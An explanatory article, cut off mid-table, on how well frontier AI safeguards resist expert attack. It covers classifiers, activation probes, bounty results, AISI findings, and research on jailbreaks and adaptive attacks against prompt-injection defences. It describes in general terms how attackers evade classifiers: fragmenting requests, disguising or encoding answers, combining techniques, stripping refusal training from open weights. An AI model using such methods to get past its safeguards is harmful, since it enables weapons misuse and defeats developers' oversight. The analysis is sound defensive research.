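# Do the safeguards on frontier AI models hold up under expert attack?

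## What model safeguards are and what counts as breaking one

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop people from using an AI model to make weapons, break into computer networks or do other serious harm. The companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train them to decline certain requests. They also use safeguards outside the model, such as rules about who may have an account and software that screens conversations. Developers and governments test safeguards by red-teaming, in which skilled people look for a system's weaknesses by attacking it with permission.

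In December 2025 the British government published the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of tests on more than 30 leading models. Safeguards were getting better. Experts at the Institute (AISI) needed 10 minutes to get past one model's protection against biological misuse, and more than 7 hours to do the same to a model released six months later. However, they got past the safeguards on every system they tested. Whether the improvement matters more than the remaining weaknesses depends on what the safeguards do and what the testers counted as a break.

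### The layers that a request meets

When a model runs on its developer's own servers, the developer decides who may use it before any request arrives. In June 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, with heavy safeguards, was for the public, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer, was for a small group of trusted organisations that work on cyber defence. An access check like this screens customers but doesn't reveal what they will later ask for, such as help with producing a biological weapon. It also depends on how well the developer knows its customers. When the US government ordered Anthropic that month to cut off foreign nationals, the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

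The request then goes to a classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system that reads the text and blocks what it classifies as harmful. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper, classifiers on requests and answers are now standard for frontier models because training alone does not yet prevent all misuse. Because a classifier relies only on the text, it can miss a disguised request, particularly when it is weaker than the model it protects. The AI Security Institute warns of cases where the attacker and the model converse in a language or encoding that the classifier does not understand.

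A classifier also cannot identify who sent a request. This matters more for cybersecurity than for biological weapons, because security professionals break into systems as part of their job. In a July 2026 post on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic puts exploit development and penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a client's network) in a category it calls high-risk dual use. Legitimate and criminal work in this category differ in who does it and under what authorisation, which the text of a request seldom shows. For now, Anthropic blocks the whole category. It also sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. As a result, ordinary users encounter false positives, which are harmless requests that a safeguard blocks.

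If the classifier lets the request through, the next safeguard is the model's refusal training. The model can use the whole conversation and generally interprets more of it than a small classifier would. Its weakness is that developers have also trained it to do what users ask. Kumari's *Explained* (Business Standard, November 2026) describes a jailbreak as exploiting the gap between those two aims.

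A probe checks a model's activations, the internal numbers it produces while computing its answer, for patterns that go with harmful requests. Probes are attractive partly because text classifiers add delay and require extra computation. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a set of tests from the research organisation FAR.AI, that probes can also be harder to evade than text filters in many cases, because they are tied to the model's own processing of what it is about to produce. They also recommend monitoring the model's written reasoning, where unsafe compliance may appear before it reaches the answer. A probe has little to detect, however, if nothing in the model's activations marks the request as harmful.

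Another classifier checks the finished answer before the user sees it. It has better evidence than the classifier that checks the question, because the harmful content appears in the answer even if the question looked innocent. It does worse when the answer is obscured or when the user has spread a harmful project over many harmless-looking exchanges. Timm and colleagues therefore advise developers to build filters that consider the conversation's history.

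These checks all take seconds, and slower ones follow. In May 2025 Anthropic described a second set of classifiers, more powerful than the real-time ones, which run offline and look for probable jailbreaks. The developer can then ban the account and fix the weakness. Offline monitoring can't take back answers the user already has, but Anthropic expected the attackers it worried about to need dozens of queries over weeks or months, so catching them early would still deny them most of the answers they need.

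Developers use the term "defence in depth" for layering several safeguards so that an attacker has to get past all of them. How much protection the extra layers add depends on whether they fail on different requests. If three layers each missed one harmful request in ten, one in a thousand would get through if the misses were independent, but one in ten would if all three missed the same requests.

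There is some evidence that real layers tend to miss the same requests. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tested four text classifiers and three monitors of internal activations on 647 harmful requests, using an open model, Gemma-4-31B, as the protected system. At a common setting, each monitor caught requests that the model would have refused anyway 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as requests the model would have answered. Fifteen of the 21 possible pairs of monitors missed requests together more often than independent failures would predict. When Karne held the false positive rate at 1%, no pair in which either monitor could block a request did better than the best single monitor. These were publicly available classifiers and home-made probes, and the proprietary stacks at Anthropic or OpenAI may well behave differently. Retraining also seems to fix at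 least part of the weakness, since it raised one classifier's catch rate on the answered requests from 24% to 89%. Still, multiplying the strengths of individual layers is not a sound way to estimate the strength of a stack.

### Jailbreaks and universal jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Some jailbreaks are much more serious than others. Kumari cites Microsoft's definition, a technique that causes a system's safeguards to fail, and adds that the consequences depend on what those safeguards were meant to prevent. Some people count getting Claude to reveal its system prompt (the standing instructions it runs under) as a jailbreak, but Anthropic does not try to prevent this and publishes those instructions itself.

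Testers who care about severe misuse look for a universal jailbreak, a single jailbreak that works on a wide range of harmful requests. Severe misuse involves many steps and therefore many questions, and an attacker who has to invent a new jailbreak for each question will be slow and conspicuous. Testers have used different numbers or tests to define "a wide range".

The AI Security Institute (AISI) defines a strong universal jailbreak as one that extracts information that violates the developer's policies, with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards. At FAR.AI, Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal when its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, exceeds 75% in at least one of five risk areas (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, cyber), each with 72 requests. Automated judges accept an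 answer if it complies with the request, stays on the subject and contains at least half of the items on a checklist of harmful content. They do not check whether the content is correct.

Anthropic's current standard for a universal jailbreak is broader and sets no threshold. A minor jailbreak gets into the safety margin but no further, a narrow harmful one unblocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unblocks "an entire class of harmful behaviors". The company has used other standards before. In May 2025 it wrote of jailbreaks that extract detailed and accurate information for most questions in a domain. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a test in which participants had to get answers to all ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak.

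These differences can change whether a technique counts as breaking a safeguard. One technique might get specific, relevant but often wrong answers to 60 of the 72 chemical requests. It would easily meet FAR.AI's standard, but it would fail AISI's if an unprotected model would have got the answers right. It would probably fail the ten-question test as well, because a technique that succeeds five times in six has only about a 16% chance of ten successes in a row, assuming that the questions are independent. Another technique might get flawless answers to 45 of the 72. It would meet Anthropic's standard of May 2025 but not FAR.AI's, though an expert reviewing both techniques would surely worry more about this one.

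In a similar case in June 2026, Amazon researchers used prompts to get past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. This was a jailbreak by the plain definition, because the classifiers should have blocked the request and did not. The US government responded by imposing export controls. Anthropic classed the finding as minor because the behaviour fell within the safety margin and weaker models, including some from other developers, completed the same tasks when the company tested them. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but it disputed only the importance of the result, not what the researchers had done. Earlier that month, it had also rejected a hacker's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after launch, as SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported.

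A common scale for rating jailbreaks may eventually settle such disputes. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published a draft framework that rates a jailbreak's severity separately from the likelihood that someone will find and use it. The Forum advised against relying on the draft while it collects comments, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

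### Who attacks, and with what access

A result also depends on the attacker's skill. AISI's 7 hours were expert work, and the institute expects that a novice would take far longer to develop a similar attack. Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI compared skill more directly by assembling 1,000 attacks at random from a library of known techniques and having one experienced red-teamer assemble another 500 from the same library. On the models that broke at all, the red-teamer's set produced roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks as the random set, from half as many attempts.

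All 1,500 of those attacks were static, meaning the testers fixed them in advance and did not adjust them to the model's answers. In an adaptive attack, the attacker studies the model's response to each attempt and revises the next one, either by hand or with a program that automates the search. An attack that uses several messages is still static if a script determined them all beforehand. Timm and colleagues, who call adaptive attacks "dynamic", left them out because an iterative search against a live model costs too much to repeat across thousands of combinations. They acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where static ones tend to fail. Passing a static test therefore shows that a model resists known methods in known combinations, but a patient expert may still get through. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated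 technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

An attacker's options also depend on their access to the model. A member of the public has a chat window. A customer using the programming interface (API), as FAR.AI's testers did, can also write the system prompt and supply the earlier turns of a conversation, and so can manipulate more of the input. Some customers can fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data) or use an interface that lacks certain safeguards, and the AI Security Institute warns that both may create weaknesses that are hard to fix. Open-weight models give attackers the most access, because anyone can download their parameters and run them. An attacker can cheaply remove the refusal training and switch off any accompanying classifier, and the developer cannot patch the downloaded copy.

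Official testers may have a different kind of privileged access. Anthropic has promised designated US government partners early access to its new models and their safeguards, with its own technical staff working alongside them. A tester who knows how the layers work, or which one stopped the last attempt, will usually find a weakness sooner than a criminal would, so the hours that tester spends understate how long an outsider would need. A safeguard that withstands privileged testing also deserves more confidence than one that has withstood only public attacks.

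### Whether, at what cost, and with what harm

Much of the argument over safeguards conflates whether someone can break them, how hard that is, and what harm follows. There is little disagreement that they can be broken. Anthropic concedes that it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, and AISI found much the same when it attacked safeguards.

Models differ in how much effort it takes to break their safeguards, and even one that blocks 98% of attacks can be almost certain to fail against a persistent attacker. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. For chemical misuse, its November 2026 reports put that chance at 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of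 breaking Neon's safeguards within about a dozen attempts and Astra's within about fifty. Real attempts are not independent, since good attackers learn from failure and developers ban accounts, so the actual numbers may differ.

Showing that a broken safeguard could lead to harm takes separate evidence. The AI Security Institute cautions, of its own figures, that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because it does not show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. Timm and colleagues also did not assess how much the answers they obtained would help an attacker. Anthropic calls this help "capability gain", meaning what a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools already allow. Under its draft scale, a jailbreak that scores zero on capability gain gets the lowest rating, however easily it works.

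## The view that layered safeguards hold well enough

The people who build safeguards claim that several layers together can make serious misuse so slow, costly and easy to spot that few attackers would finish a dangerous project before the developer noticed. They do not claim to stop every attack. Anthropic has published the most detailed version of this argument, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) supports part of it.

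*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) explains how the company planned to protect Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under a stricter internal standard. The standard calls for safeguards that are "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic planned to meet it by making jailbreaks harder to find, detecting the ones that people find anyway, and then fixing the weaknesses. Anthropic does not intend the new measures to stop non-universal jailbreaks or to withhold single facts that anyone can look up, such as the formula of a nerve agent.

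According to Anthropic, a person without expertise gains much from a model only if its answers are reliable, because that person can't check them. The model must also help with nearly every question a harmful project raises, in enough correct detail to act on. Only a universal jailbreak provides all of this. By this argument, safeguards that block universal jailbreaks can let through a fair number of harmful answers and still prevent most of the harm.

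### How constitutional classifiers work

The main layer in Anthropic's design is a pair of classifiers trained from a written list of rules, called a constitution, that covers both permitted and forbidden content. The version for chemical weapons permits explanations of high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, but forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals or scaling up their production. Anthropic found the rules on permitted content essential for keeping false positives down, presumably because a classifier trained only on forbidden examples would flag chemistry in general.

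Anthropic then turns the rules into training examples. A model without refusal training writes requests that span both halves of the list and answers them. Another model removes the cases where the first one refused by accident. Anthropic translates the remaining examples, paraphrases them and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers learn to recognise forbidden subjects even when they are disguised. It also has a model invent new attacks from descriptions of old ones. Finally, it adds harmless requests from contractors.

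One classifier checks the request for forbidden subjects and for attempts to agree on a code with the model, since the classifier that checks the output might not recognize a coded answer as harmful. As the model writes, that second classifier estimates after every token (a word or part of a word) how likely the whole answer is to turn out harmful, and it cuts the answer off as soon as the estimate passes a threshold. Text still reaches the user at the normal speed.

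The classifier judges an answer while it is still being written, but each training example has a single label, harmful or harmless, for the complete answer. The classifier makes an estimate at every token, and training penalises the distance between each estimate and that label. In use, however, one high estimate is enough to end the answer, and the system can't reverse that decision. Anthropic therefore trains on (1 − ω) × the current token's estimate + ω × the highest estimate so far, and raises ω steadily from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. After that, training scores only the highest estimate so far, which is also what determines whether an answer is stopped in use.

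Because harm is defined in a written list, Anthropic can respond to a new threat by editing the list and generating new examples, without waiting to collect enough real attacks.

### What the first tests found

To test a prototype, Anthropic ran a bounty programme through HackerOne, a platform where companies pay outsiders to find security flaws. It invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and described the system's design to them. Each could earn up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got answers to ten CBRN questions. An answer passed if it scored at least half as high on a checklist of harmful details as the average answer from a model without safeguards. For most of the programme, participants could also resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed. Anthropic estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval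 3,242 to 7,417). Its usual figure of "over 3,000 hours" matches the low end of that range.

None of the 113 jailbreaks that participants submitted got the model to answer all ten questions, and only nine got it to answer more than six. When Anthropic required answers as detailed as an unprotected model's, no submission got more than five. One submission initially appeared to be a complete success, but a programming error had let participants see up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. The error was in the software around the classifier, which had itself worked, and this is a reason to test the whole system as well as its parts.

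The bounty also gave some direct evidence on layering. Anthropic ran a sample of the participants' prompts against different combinations of safeguards. A model with no safeguards gave a qualifying answer about 16% of the time, probably because the participants had altered the questions so much to get past the classifiers. Refusal training lowered the rate only to 14%. Adding the classifier on requests cut it to 2%, and adding the one on answers cut it to 0.5%, so at least on these prompts, the second classifier caught most of what the first had missed.

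However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it too strict to sell. Anthropic then built a more practical version, with a much longer list of permitted content, and tested it on thousands of automatically generated jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons. Anthropic reported that 86% of attempts succeeded with refusal training alone and 4.4% with the classifiers added. Refusals of real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. The 3,000 hours of red-teaming had tested only the prototype, and no human red-teamers had targeted the later version when Anthropic published these results.

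The system did less well in a public test in February 2025. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The system held for five days, but in the last two, four participants got all eight answers, and Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal. The company pointed out that real attackers would have a harder time. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a criminal would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when in normal use it could have investigated suspicious users and closed the gaps. Both points are fair, but we can't tell from them how much longer the system would have lasted.

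Simon Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, objected to the target itself because he thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Anthropic's paper offers a partial answer with a simple model of a weapons project as a series of steps. In this model, a safeguard that fails more often than it works can still stop nearly every project. If an attacker gets a detailed answer 60% of the time, as the most successful red-teamer did, the chance of getting one at all of ten steps is 0.6 to the power of ten, or about 0.6%.

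Anthropic calls the model illustrative, and it assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard. Neither assumption holds for real steps. In the bounty, more than 30 submissions succeeded on the easiest question and four on the hardest. The biosecurity experts whom Anthropic consulted also said that these projects often have one or more bottlenecks. A partial jailbreak that gets the bottleneck question answered could be nearly as useful as a universal one, while one that gets only the other questions answered could be of very little use. Willison's objection is therefore right for some projects, but we can't identify them by counting the questions answered.

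### What the successor changed

By January 2026, when Anthropic described its new Constitutional Classifiers++ system, further red-teaming had found two kinds of attack that the old design handled badly. Some attackers scattered fragments of a harmful request through a harmless text. Others got the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless without the question. Both exploited the fact that one classifier saw only the request and the other saw only the answer.

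Attacks of this kind make the model's answers worse, because the model has to handle the disguise as well as the question. Anthropic tested two of them on Claude Opus 4 with GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. Supporters of layered safeguards count this loss as part of the protection, since a novice who can't spot mistakes gets little from a model that is wrong half the time. But the gap between the two results worried Anthropic. If some disguises reduce accuracy much less than others, attackers can probably find ones that reduce it even less.

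The first change replaced the old pair of classifiers with a single "exchange classifier" that checks the request and the answer together. A harmful answer that looks harmless on its own is easier to recognise alongside the request that produced it. The new classifier worked better than the old pair but took about 50% more computing, because a larger model had to check every answer.

The second change was to screen traffic in two stages. A small classifier checks everything and passes the suspicious cases, about a tenth of the traffic, to a stronger classifier that makes the decision. The small classifier can be oversensitive because its false alarms lead to a second check rather than a refusal. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this cut the computation needed by a factor of 5.4.

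For its third change, Anthropic replaced the small classifier with a probe on the protected model's activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm. It requires almost no extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. In Anthropic's example for an open model, the probe needed about 377,000 operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for even a small separate classifier.

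Because simple probes tend to give false alarms, Anthropic made two adjustments in training. It averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd word could not get a harmless answer flagged. It also gave most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. Without that weighting, training would have penalized the probe for giving low scores to the harmless opening of a harmful answer.

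In the finished system, the probe screens all traffic and passes on about 5.5% of it, which gets a final score of 0.55 × the probe's score + 0.45 × the stronger classifier's score. In Karne's tests, monitors missed many of the same requests, and adding a second one that could block on its own did not help. Anthropic also found overlap, but less between the probe and a text classifier than between two text classifiers. When it averaged the scores of the probe and a small text classifier, the combination let fewer attacks through than either did alone. A second monitor may be worth adding only if it misses somewhat different attacks from the first and the system combines their scores.

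Anthropic tested each design in a bounty programme that used CBRN questions. It counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of the target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Red-team attempts | High-risk breaks | Breaks per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (old design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
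| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages, without probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final system faced an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming. Its one high-risk break took 30 hours to find, and nobody found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions. During a month of background testing on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, it flagged one request in 2,000. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% more computation and that its refusal rate is 87% lower than the first system's 0.38% from 2025. The refusal rate was about a third lower than that of the old design as Anthropic ran it for the new tests.

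The savings are clear, but the gain in strength is less certain than it looks in the table. Attackers broke the old design thirteen times and the new one once, which are small numbers, and the old design faced more than three times as many attempts. If the two systems were equally strong and the attempts independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in seven. Anthropic also changed the questions and the payment scheme between some of the tests.

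A footnote in the same paper is a more serious problem for this view. Bounty participants had tested a two-stage design without the probe, and none found a jailbreak that made it answer every question in as much detail as an unprotected model. Expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty that ends without a universal jailbreak is therefore good evidence that its participants could not find one, but weaker evidence that the best attackers could not.

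### Ten minutes and seven hours

Those figures come from the company that built the classifiers, whereas AISI, an outside body, ran its own two tests of protection against biological misuse. Breaking one model's safeguards took 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness. On a model released six months later, it took more than 7 hours and required the expert to develop a new universal jailbreak. The two attacks ended up about equally effective, so the models differed in how much effort the attack took.

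The change in the kind of work may matter more than the hours, because far fewer people can invent a new attack than can find a published weakness online and use it. AISI attributes progress of this sort to the layers that several companies have added. It mentions OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about safety rules before it answers, Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, and greater efforts to find and fix universal jailbreaks quickly. It also found almost no relationship between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack. The strength of the safeguards seems to depend mostly on how much work the developer puts into them. This result is encouraging for those who favour layered safeguards, because it means companies can improve protection by choosing to put more work into it.

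The comparison between these two systems doesn't support a much broader conclusion. The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, called the change a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. But AISI does not name the systems or their developers, so the comparison could be between one company's old and new models, or between models from a careless company and a careful one. It also concerns one of the best-defended risk areas.

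### Bounties, repair and retesting

If every safeguard has a weakness, it matters who finds it first and what happens next. Anthropic keeps paying people to look for weaknesses in its own safeguards. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of questions about biological threats. Accepted participants get free access to the company's most advanced model with its current classifiers, so testing continues as the defences change. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) also invited reports of universal jailbreaks that people had seen on social media or forums.

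Besides the bounty and its offline monitoring, Anthropic relies on outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. Once it learns of one, it aims to strengthen its classifiers within days to weeks, depending on the threat. It has a language model write many variations on the attack, then trains a classifier to block them. Anthropic's research found that this greatly reduces the success of similar attacks and, to a lesser degree, of dissimilar ones. New bounty submissions then show whether the fix has worked.

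The loop makes a successful attack less useful. A jailbreak that took 30 hours to find and stops working two weeks after someone uses it is a poor basis for a project that lasts many months. The attacker would have to find another, and perhaps a third, drawing more attention each time.

Outsiders can't easily check how well this process of finding and fixing jailbreaks works. Bounty participants sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers even the jailbreaks Anthropic has already fixed, unless the company consents to disclosure. There are good reasons not to publish a working attack on a biological safeguard, but keeping the fixed ones secret also hides how many there were and how long each took to fix. Those numbers would be better evidence of how well the process works than the size of the reward is.

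It is also hard to judge how visible an attacker would be. Participants in the latest bounty made about 114 attempts an hour on average. At that rate, 30 hours of searching would mean some 3,400 attempts, and an ordinary customer who tried that often to get help with weapons ought to stand out. A less ambitious attacker would be harder to notice. By Gray Swan's figures, about fifty attempts give an even chance of one chemical break on GPT-6.2 Astra, and someone could spread those over several accounts. Anthropic did not measure, in either of its classifier papers, how often its monitoring would catch such a person. The red-team hours record how long the classifiers held against people the company had no wish to ban, so they leave out the layer of monitoring and bans, which may be among the most important.

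The classifiers have also changed since those tests. The first ones Anthropic deployed with Claude Opus 4 covered only biological weapons. Anthropic extended them to cybersecurity with Claude Fable 5, and the detailed results for CBRN questions on Sonnet 4.5 are little evidence of how well they hold up there.

### The value of delay

AISI argues that safeguards can be worth having even if all of them eventually fail. Its argument uses the idea of an adaptation buffer, the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its wide availability to attackers.

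The argument starts from the falling cost of AI. As algorithms improve and computing becomes more efficient, many developers will be able to produce capabilities that only the richest laboratories can produce today, and some of them will not add safeguards. Safeguards on the leading models can't prevent this, but they can keep a capability out of most attackers' hands until it becomes cheap elsewhere. AISI expects that in the meantime people will put the capability to beneficial use, governments will strengthen their rules and society will become more resilient. For example, if a model can find flaws in widely used software, its developer can let defenders use it to find and fix them before criminals have a similar model.

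On this view, a safeguard should be compared with the same model released without one. A safeguard that takes seven hours of expert work to break falls well short of perfect security, but it is a large improvement over a model that would answer anybody on the first day.

Supporters sometimes confuse the hours it takes to break a safeguard with the buffer the safeguard provides, though. The buffer has to last for months for governments and companies to use it, while a single expert can get past a safeguard in a working day. The effect on the buffer depends on what happens after the break. If the expert is a tester who reports it, or a criminal whose jailbreak stops working within two weeks, most attackers never benefit and the buffer survives. If the expert posts the jailbreak online and the developer is slow to respond, seven hours of work ends the buffer for everybody.

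The buffer is also fairly short. AISI cites external estimates that freely downloadable models are four to eight months behind the best proprietary ones, which limits the delay that safeguards can provide on any model that is not far ahead of its rivals. The delay helps only if somebody uses it to patch software, screen orders for dangerous materials or stockpile vaccines, and the model's developer controls very little of that.

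### The attacker that the case assumes

Much of this argument assumes an attacker with limited expertise. Anthropic's threshold for stronger protection concerns individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want significant help in making or using a CBRN weapon. Such people have long projects, many questions and little ability to tell a good answer from a bad one. The safeguards are well suited to stopping them because they need to come back repeatedly and because some jailbreaks make the model less accurate.

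A more knowledgeable attacker is harder to stop. A trained biologist may need help with only a few steps and could recognise a wrong answer without a grader, so a partial jailbreak might be enough. Asking fewer questions also gives a monitor fewer chances to notice anything. Anthropic would reply that such a person gains less from the model. That is often true, but less so as models start to outperform specialists. By AISI's measurements, the leading models of 2025 already gave better advice on troubleshooting laboratory experiments than experts with doctorates.

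The case also tends to assume that the person who finds a jailbreak is the person who uses it. People skilled at manipulating models seldom want to build weapons, but that helps only if they keep their jailbreaks to themselves or report them to a bounty programme, and a buyer might pay more than a $35,000 reward. Anthropic monitors forums and black markets, which could catch a jailbreak advertised for sale but would probably miss one passed privately between two people.

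The latest break took 30 hours, which would discourage a casual attacker but hardly trouble a determined group with a year to work. Automation reduces the patience needed, since a program can keep trying long after a person would have given up, but it also produces many failed attempts. Against an attacker who automates, the case for layered safeguards depends less on how often the classifiers refuse than on how soon the developer notices the pattern of failures and closes the accounts.

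## The view that skilled attackers will keep getting through

Many researchers who specialise in attacking machine-learning systems, including some at companies that build safeguards for language models, expect every such safeguard to fail once a capable person has studied it. They accept that a good safeguard slows attackers down, but they think attackers have advantages that better engineering is unlikely to remove.

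The developer has to decide in advance how the system will respond to anything a person might type, in any language, format or order, while the attacker needs only one input that the developer did not prepare for. Finding that input may take little invention, because known techniques can be combined. Someone who knows twenty techniques can make 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three, and a safeguard that stops each technique alone may not stop every combination.

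The developer also has to move first. It trains the model, sets the thresholds of its classifiers and releases the system, and the attacker can then study the finished product and learn from every refusal. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should test their defences with this order in mind. Security researchers usually assume that an attacker knows how a system works and has plenty of computing power, so that a defence can't pass a test merely because the tester lacked either. Research on image-recognition systems shows why this matters. Leading conferences have published many defences against images altered to cause mistakes, and researchers have regularly broken them with variants of simple, known attacks.

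### Why refusal training is brittle

The usual explanation of why refusals fail comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which traced the problem to two features of how developers train models.

They called the first "competing objectives". A developer trains a model to predict text, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and these aims can conflict. Wei and colleagues gave the example of InstructGPT, an OpenAI model whose training method GPT-4 built on. Put roughly, its training maximised

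reward for good answers − β × distance from the original model + γ × success at predicting ordinary text,

where β and γ set how much the last two terms count. Only the first term can reward a refusal. The other two keep the model close to what it was before it learned to refuse, so even safety training involves a compromise. An attacker can look for requests on which the compromise favours answering, for example by adding harmless-looking instructions that are hard to follow while also refusing.

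To test this explanation, Wei and colleagues compared two such techniques with versions reworded so that they no longer discouraged a refusal. On GPT-4, the success rate fell from 22% to 6% for one technique and from 25% to zero for the other, consistent with their explanation.

The second feature, "mismatched generalization", arises because a model learns from an enormous variety of text, but developers train it to refuse on a much narrower range of examples. It may therefore understand a harmful request in an unusual form but not refuse it. When Wei and colleagues put harmful requests into a common text encoding, GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand them. The more capable GPT-4 could read them and answered about a third, so its extra ability had created a weakness that the older model did not have.

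The researchers then tried about thirty techniques on 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming. For every request, at least one technique worked on GPT-4 and at least one worked on Claude v1.3. They also tested their three best techniques on 317 requests they had not seen while designing the attacks. At least one of the three worked on 96% of these with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude. They counted any on-topic answer as a success, without checking whether it was correct, which is a much easier standard than the one AISI uses for a universal jailbreak.

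Claude's results also suggested that blocking one kind of attack might do little to stop others. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to resist harmful role play, and none of the role-play attacks worked on it. It even refused a harmless request presented as role play. But other techniques got it to answer all 32 harmful requests.

Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models and more data alone would not solve the problem. They called for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a weaker filter will miss anything that only the stronger model can interpret.

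Later researchers extended the account to new kinds of input. *Speak Out of Turn* (2024) applied it to multi-turn conversations, which safety training then seldom covered, and *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024) applied it to models that also take images. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tested mismatched generalization by combining techniques that a model could resist one at a time, and reported support for the explanation. This agrees with the original experiments, in which combinations were the strongest attacks.

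This account is still a hypothesis, because Wei and colleagues could not inspect the training of GPT-4 or Claude and had only indirect evidence. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) refines their two causes by looking at the kinds of language used at each stage of training, but it warns that researchers still don't understand well why particular attacks succeed.

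Their prediction about scale has held up fairly well, since the AI Security Institute found little connection between capability and resistance to attack. But the prediction only covers the case where developers do nothing else, and they have since added layers that don't share all the weaknesses of refusal training. Some of these, such as Anthropic's probes on a model's own activations, come closer to the parity that Wei and colleagues wanted.

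OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that persistent experts could still get the model itself to give harmful answers about biology. A separate classifier identified the serious cases, and the final version of the complete system blocked them. Experts could still get past refusal training three years after *Jailbroken*, but doing so no longer meant they had got past the whole system.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

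Researchers have proposed many defences to make up for weak refusals, and their papers often report that hardly any attacks succeed. Nasr and colleagues, whose team included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, suspected that the tests were too easy. Most tests relied on a fixed collection of old attacks, or on automated attacks that nobody had adjusted to the defence. The team attacked twelve published defences with methods adapted to each one. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

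Only two of the twelve defences were designed mainly to stop jailbreaks. RPO adds a protective instruction, optimised against known attacks, to the prompt. Circuit Breakers retrains the model on examples of attacks. On a standard set of harmful requests, the adaptive attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and every time against Circuit Breakers.

The other ten protect against prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in an email, web page or file that the model reads on its user's behalf. The attacker and the aim differ from those in a jailbreak, but the designers made the same mistake in testing. Fixed attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore hidden instructions, but the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time. Data Sentinel's designers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but the adaptive attack got past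 it every time. The same happened to StruQ, another defence that relies on training.

Nasr and colleagues compared the remaining seven on 80 tasks in which a model acts as an assistant with tools such as email and a calendar. The fixed attack used a standard template, while the adaptive attack was a program that could make up to 800 attempts at each task.

| Defence | How it works | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive attack | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive attack |
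|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No added protection | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
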